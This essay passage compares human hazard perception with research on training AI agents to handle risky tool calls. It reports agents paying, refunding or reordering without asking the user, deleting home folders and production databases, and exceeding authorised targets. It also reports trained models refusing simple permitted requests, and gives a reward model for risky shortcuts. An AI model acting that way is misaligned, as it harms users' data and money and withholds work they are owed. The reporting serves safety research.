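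Theeuwes argues that people rely more heavily on such expectations when they are busy, because they have less time to look elsewhere. They may then miss an unexpected hazard completely instead of noticing it late. In a study of crashes in instrumented cars, about 34% of the drivers who crashed did not react at all before the crash. This fits the argument, although drivers may also fail to react because they are tired or using a phone.

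Workload affects skilled people as well. McKenna and Farrand (1999), in *The Role of Automaticity in Driving*, gave drivers a second mental task during a hazard perception test. Performance fell, and it fell more for experienced drivers than for novices. This suggests that experienced drivers search for hazards with effort rather than automatically, so another task can interrupt the search. Lehtonen and colleagues found that working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds, didn't predict performance within either age group when people only watched videos. In earlier studies, it had mattered when people also had to do something else, such as steer. A test in which people only watch videos may therefore overestimate how well they notice hazards while driving.

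*Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* (Uddin, Albert and colleagues, 2020) found that US construction workers were better at recognising dangers from gravity, motion, electricity and temperature than from pressure, chemicals and radiation. This is probably partly because some dangers are easier to see. Anyone can see an unguarded edge or a moving truck, but a pipe under high pressure may look the same as an empty one. Visibility doesn't explain the result for electricity, though, since a live wire looks like a dead one. Workers may have learned to associate wires with danger, as experienced drivers have with parked vans. Safety trainers sometimes give crews a list of energy sources to look for one by one, so that they don't rely on what catches their eye.

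### Overrating one's own skill

Most people think they are better than average at driving. Svenson (1981), in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, asked students in the United States and Sweden to compare themselves with the other people in the room. In the US group, 93% rated themselves more skilful than the median driver, as did 69% of the Swedish group. At most half of a group can be above its median, so many of these students must have been wrong, although we can't tell from the survey which ones.

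Confidence is a poor guide to how well someone perceives hazards. Sun and Hua asked drivers how sure they were of their risk ratings. More experienced drivers were more confident, but confidence was almost unrelated to how dangerous drivers rated the hazards or how many they had responded to. Someone who misses a hazard and comes to no harm usually never learns that it was there, so the mistake gives them no reason to become less confident.

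Training can make overconfidence worse. TRL cites several driver courses that worsened some measures of safety. The usual explanations are that courses encourage people to start driving younger, or that they raise people's confidence more than their skill, so they take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

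## Training models to recognise risky actions

Developers can train a model to handle risky tool calls with more care. Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned small open models on examples of careful behaviour, while OpenAI rewarded its coding agents for careful behaviour during training. Both methods helped in situations like those the models had trained on, but were much less reliable elsewhere.

### Tools that declare their effects

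Kovalenko and Redchych built EffectWorld, a simulated office in which an assistant uses 18 tools to manage contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. Each tool declares one of four effects:

| Effect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer from its inputs alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | Find events |
| Write | Makes a change that the assistant can correct later | Create an event |
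| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches other people or moves money | Send an email |

Each tool also declares whether it is idempotent and which records it reads and changes. These declarations let a program, called the verifier, check a run without a human or another model judging it. The verifier replays the run's calls on a fresh copy of the office and applies three rules. The user must have agreed to a proposal before each destructive call, the assistant must not repeat a write that isn't idempotent, and it must read a record before changing it. A run counts as a success only if the assistant follows these rules, reaches the goal, reports the right facts and leaves unrelated records alone.

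A scripted user replies to the assistant and agrees to every proposal it recognises, even one to act on the wrong record. A "confirmed" call is therefore one that the assistant asked about, and a real user might not want it.

By default, the model sees a tool's name, description and inputs but not its declared effect. The system prompt states the rules, including an instruction to confirm before any irreversible action. Both trained and untrained models had this instruction.

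Kovalenko and Redchych then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, continuing its training on 20,975 examples of the behaviour they wanted. Of these, 5,976 were correct runs from EffectWorld, and the rest came from public collections of tool use. They trained a small add-on with 26 million weights and left the original 4 billion unchanged.

### Task success and asking first

The results depend on whether one looks at task success or at asking before destructive calls:

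| Test | Success, untrained | Success, trained | Unconfirmed destructive calls, untrained | Unconfirmed destructive calls, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of office task (498) | 53% | 99% | 94 | Almost none |
| Online shop (547) | 74% | 83% | 7 | 24 |

On a harder set of office tasks, with unfamiliar kinds of request and some irrelevant tools, success rose from 52% to 82% and violations of the three rules fell from 0.15 to 0.004 per task. The trained model therefore stayed cautious when handling new kinds of request, as long as it was using familiar tools.

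The shop has 17 tools for finding products, placing and cancelling orders, and requesting refunds. None of these tools appeared in training, and they share no names or inputs with the office tools. The trained model completed more of the shop tasks but asked less often before paying, cancelling or requesting a refund. In the 28 tasks that involved a purchase, trained models paid without asking 13 to 19 times. In one run, a model correctly asked before paying, but then placed the order two more times because the user didn't like the wording of its answer.

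Some caution did carry over. The trained Qwen handled 86% of refunds for delivered orders correctly, which includes asking first, but only 32% of purchases. Perhaps this is because a refund resembles cancelling an event, which the agent in the training examples always confirmed with the user, while a purchase resembles creating an event, which it did without asking.

The untrained model was just as uneven. With the same instruction to confirm, it made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in the office and only seven in the shop. Qwen apparently already tended to ask before spending money, and the training weakened that tendency, so the shop result is worse than a failure to transfer.

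Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop also rose for three other small models, from 1 to 45 for Qwen3-1.7B, from 2 to 6 for Phi-4-mini and from 2 to 39 for Falcon3-3B. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the untrained versions completed only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks and may rarely have reached payment.

### Names, effects and labels

Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model learned to ask in response to the names of the office tools, not their effects. Their explanation is plausible, but the shop also differs from the office in its inputs, records and vocabulary, so the result doesn't establish that the names were the cause.

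They tried to break the link by writing each tool's declared effect into its description, much as a Model Context Protocol hint does, and by giving the office tools alternative names in a third of the EffectWorld examples. In the shop, unconfirmed destructive calls fell from 24 to 19, and the share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. The reduction in rule violations wasn't statistically significant, and the untrained model still did better. Effect hints had also barely helped models without such training. Kovalenko and Redchych suspect that two sets of alternative names were too few, and suggest renaming every tool in every example.

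Other changes to the training examples made the model less careful in the shop:

| Change to the examples | Success in the shop | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 24 |
| Effect labels and alternative names | 83.9% | 19 |
| Cases where the needed tool is missing | 77.9% | 42 |
| Cases where the available tools don't fit | 73.9% | 64 |

The cases in the last row were meant to fix a different problem. When no tool fitted a request, the trained model often called the one that looked closest. For example, it called a tool for the internal rate of return when asked for the external rate. With the new examples, the model correctly declined 215 of 240 such requests, up from 180, but it also began to make purchases and issue refunds without asking the user. It seems to have learned to call a tool when one fits and decline when none does, without checking with the user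 first.

The cases with a missing tool cut Falcon3-3B's calls per shop task from 6.2 to 0.01. It broke none of the three shop rules, but it completed only 17% of the tasks, about half as many as before. If violations were the only measure, it would look like the safest assistant even though it was nearly useless.

An early version of Qwen's training caused a similar problem that the office tests did not detect. Some of the public examples contained stock refusals about not having access to a tool. After training on them, Qwen completed 99% of the familiar office tasks, but on the Berkeley leaderboard it made no tool call for 374 of 400 simple requests, all of which the untrained model had answered with a call.

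### Showing the model what not to do

Kovalenko and Redchych also tested whether models learn from examples of mistakes. They made 7,580 pairs, each with a shared conversation, a correct next turn and a wrong one, such as deleting an event without asking. Unlikelihood training, the simplest of the three methods they tried, adds a penalty

L = −(1/n) Σ log(1 − p_t)

where p_t is the probability that the model gives to token t of the wrong part, and n is the number of tokens in that part. The penalty is close to 0 if the model already considers the mistake unlikely and grows as the mistake becomes more likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also suppresses the wrong turn, but pushes less as the model moves away from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the correct turn more likely relative to the wrong one. A control model had the same amount of extra training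 on correct examples only.

| Extra training | Success, harder office tasks | Success, shop | Unconfirmed destructive calls, shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct examples only | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 |
| Unlikelihood | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 |
| NPO | 77.4% | 71.3% | 16 |
| DPO | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 |

Training on the wrong examples did not improve the success rate, and it greatly lowered success in the shop. The model sometimes learned to avoid acceptable actions because they resembled mistakes. For example, some pairs discouraged handling items one at a time when a single call could handle them all. After unlikelihood training, the model successfully added several items to a cart in 30% of cases, compared with 96% for the control.

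The results for caution are less clear. DPO reduced unconfirmed destructive calls to five, slightly fewer than the untrained model made, but the model may simply have attempted fewer purchases. The counts also vary a lot by chance. When Kovalenko and Redchych repeated the NPO training with a different random seed, the model made 53 unconfirmed calls instead of 16. The drop from 24 to 19 with effect labels is small compared with that difference.

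Most of the wrong turns came from using rules to alter correct runs, so they weren't the model's own mistakes. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest using the verifier to reward the model as it practises, which would let it learn from its own errors, but they haven't tested this.

### OpenAI's simulated user

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. So during training, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent if it didn't revert them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describe the same training for the next two Codex models.

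OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long task without undoing the user's:

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves user's work, harder test | Reverts its own changes perfectly, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
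| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | – | – |

The first model with the new training scored only 0.05 higher than its predecessor. The largest increase came with GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI had also added a prompt to the Codex command-line program instructing the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user. OpenAI later disclosed that it had tested earlier models with extra cautionary prompts and had trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. Sol's lower score therefore doesn't show that it learned less from training, and it's unclear how much of the rise from 0.66 to 0.90 came from training alone.

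Such caution does not always carry over to harder situations. GPT-5.3-Codex was among the best models at avoiding destructive actions in the standard test, but in the harder test it preserved the user's work only 8% of the time. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 specifically for the harder situation. It was much better than GPT-5.4 at reverting its own changes, but only slightly better at preserving the user's.

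Avoiding damage is also easier than completing the task without causing damage. Sol's score fell from 0.83 to 0.44, the same as GPT-5.5's, when OpenAI required it to complete the task correctly as well as avoid overwriting data. If these scores are shares of runs, Sol protected the data but failed the task in 39% of them.

OpenAI instead trains models to follow whatever confirmation policy appears in the system message. This approach may transfer better, because a developer can add new kinds of action to the policy without retraining the model. In OpenAI's computer-use tests, Sol scored 0.98 on financial transactions and 0.99 on high-stakes messages. It did worse in the realistic office software described earlier, where it made some unauthorised transactions even when given a policy.

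### After the home-folder deletions

A week after the GPT-5.6 system card came out, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, responded to reports of deleted files. He attributed most of the cases to a mistake with $HOME, a variable that holds the location of the user's home folder (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sol tried to point this variable at a temporary folder and then accidentally deleted the home folder. The deletions mostly happened in full-access mode, without a sandbox or an automatic reviewer.

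If Sol thought that $HOME still pointed to the temporary folder, it understood the command but was wrong about which files the command would delete. Training it to respect the user's edits would not have helped, because it would have believed the files were its own, but printing the variable's value first would have helped. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that developers also saw the model delete production databases, which this explanation does not cover.

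OpenAI's later changes appear to have combined training with checks outside the model. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables, strengthened the automatic checks on high-risk deletions and added safety training by reinforcement learning. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) says that Codex now verifies the target of every deletion command before running it. Such a check does not depend on the model recognising the danger.

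GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview take risky actions less often than earlier models from the same developers. In OpenAI's tests, when a task was difficult or impossible, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while OpenAI reports 0% for Astra. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports destructive rates in Claude Code sessions of 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 18% to 25% for Mythos Preview. New models differ from old ones in many ways, so these comparisons can't show which part of the training helped.

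### Cues and transfer in models and people

No published study appears to have trained people and agents on the same hazards. The closest comparison is Anthropic's test of permission prompts, in which its classifier blocked the dangerous command far more often than paid testers did. But Anthropic built the classifier only for this task, so the difference is little evidence of how people or agents learn.

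The trained Qwen seems to have learned cues closer to the particular office tools than to the consequences of using them. An agent that recognised consequences would notice that money is about to leave an account, whatever the tool is called. Similarly, an experienced driver who knows why a parked van is worth checking should also be wary of a parked lorry. People rely on familiar patterns too, as when drivers at roundabouts looked left and missed a cyclist on the right.

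Training has transferred better in some tests with people. For example, practising with photographs improved where drivers looked on real roads. Qwen, by contrast, asked before making destructive calls in the shop less often after its training than before. The comparison isn't quite fair, because drivers still meet cars and pedestrians when they move from photographs to a road, whereas Qwen moved from emails to payments.

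Driving courses have also made some drivers less safe, apparently by making them overconfident. Qwen's loss of caution probably has a different cause. A short course leaves most of a driver's experience intact, but the trained add-on affects everything the model does, so it can change behaviour that nobody meant to alter.

### Feedback

Drivers often get away with a risky habit for years, and an agent can too if its training rewards finished tasks and rarely detects damage. Suppose that completing a task earns a reward of 1 and that a shortcut raises the chance of completing it by Δ. If the training environment detects damage from the shortcut with probability q and then deducts a penalty c, training favours the shortcut when

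Δ > q × c

With Δ = 0.2, q = 0.1 and c = 1 (invented numbers), the agent gains 0.2 from the shortcut and loses 0.1 on average, so it learns to take it. A developer can raise q far more easily than a driving instructor can. OpenAI's simulated user creates conflicting edits and checks whether they survive, so the agent can encounter a rare hazard thousands of times. But this works only for the kinds of damage the developer thought to include.

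Qwen was fine-tuned to imitate correct runs, so it got no feedback of this kind from trying actions and seeing what happened. Moped riders in a simulator, by contrast, had accidents themselves and reacted more strongly to the scenes where those accidents happened.

### From noticing to responding

It is unclear whether the trained Qwen failed to recognise that a purchase was irreversible or recognised it and paid anyway. Nobody asked it whether the purchase could be undone, and larger models' judgments only weakly predict their actions, so both are possible. The prompt included the instruction to confirm in both the office and the shop, so a written instruction wasn't enough.

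Novice drivers may have a similar problem. In Sun and Hua's study, higher danger ratings for hidden hazards went with faster responses only among experienced drivers. Perhaps practice connects the judgment to the response. Qwen's results fit this idea, since it confirmed reliably only with the tools it had practised on. But it may have learned to confirm without judging the risk.

### Where the comparison fails

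Models learn largely from text, so a model may have been trained on thousands of warnings about rm -rf before it ever runs the command. This could help with rare disasters, because they tend to be hard to learn from experience alone and people probably write about a lost database more often than about an uneventful clean-up. But a model can learn a rule from text, and state it correctly when asked, without having been trained to stop mid-task and apply it.

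Drivers also face more time pressure than agents, because the car keeps moving and they have to respond early. An agent can usually pause before a tool call to list a folder's contents or ask the user, so its mistakes come more from not checking than from reacting slowly.

Finally, an agent doesn't usually learn from its accidents, as a driver might from the fright of nearly hitting a cyclist. An agent that deletes someone's home folder normally starts its next session with the same weights and no memory of the deletion, so any correction has to come from its developer. This is slower, but one correction can reach every copy at once. OpenAI, for example, investigated what Sottiaux called "a handful of reports" and changed Codex for all its users.
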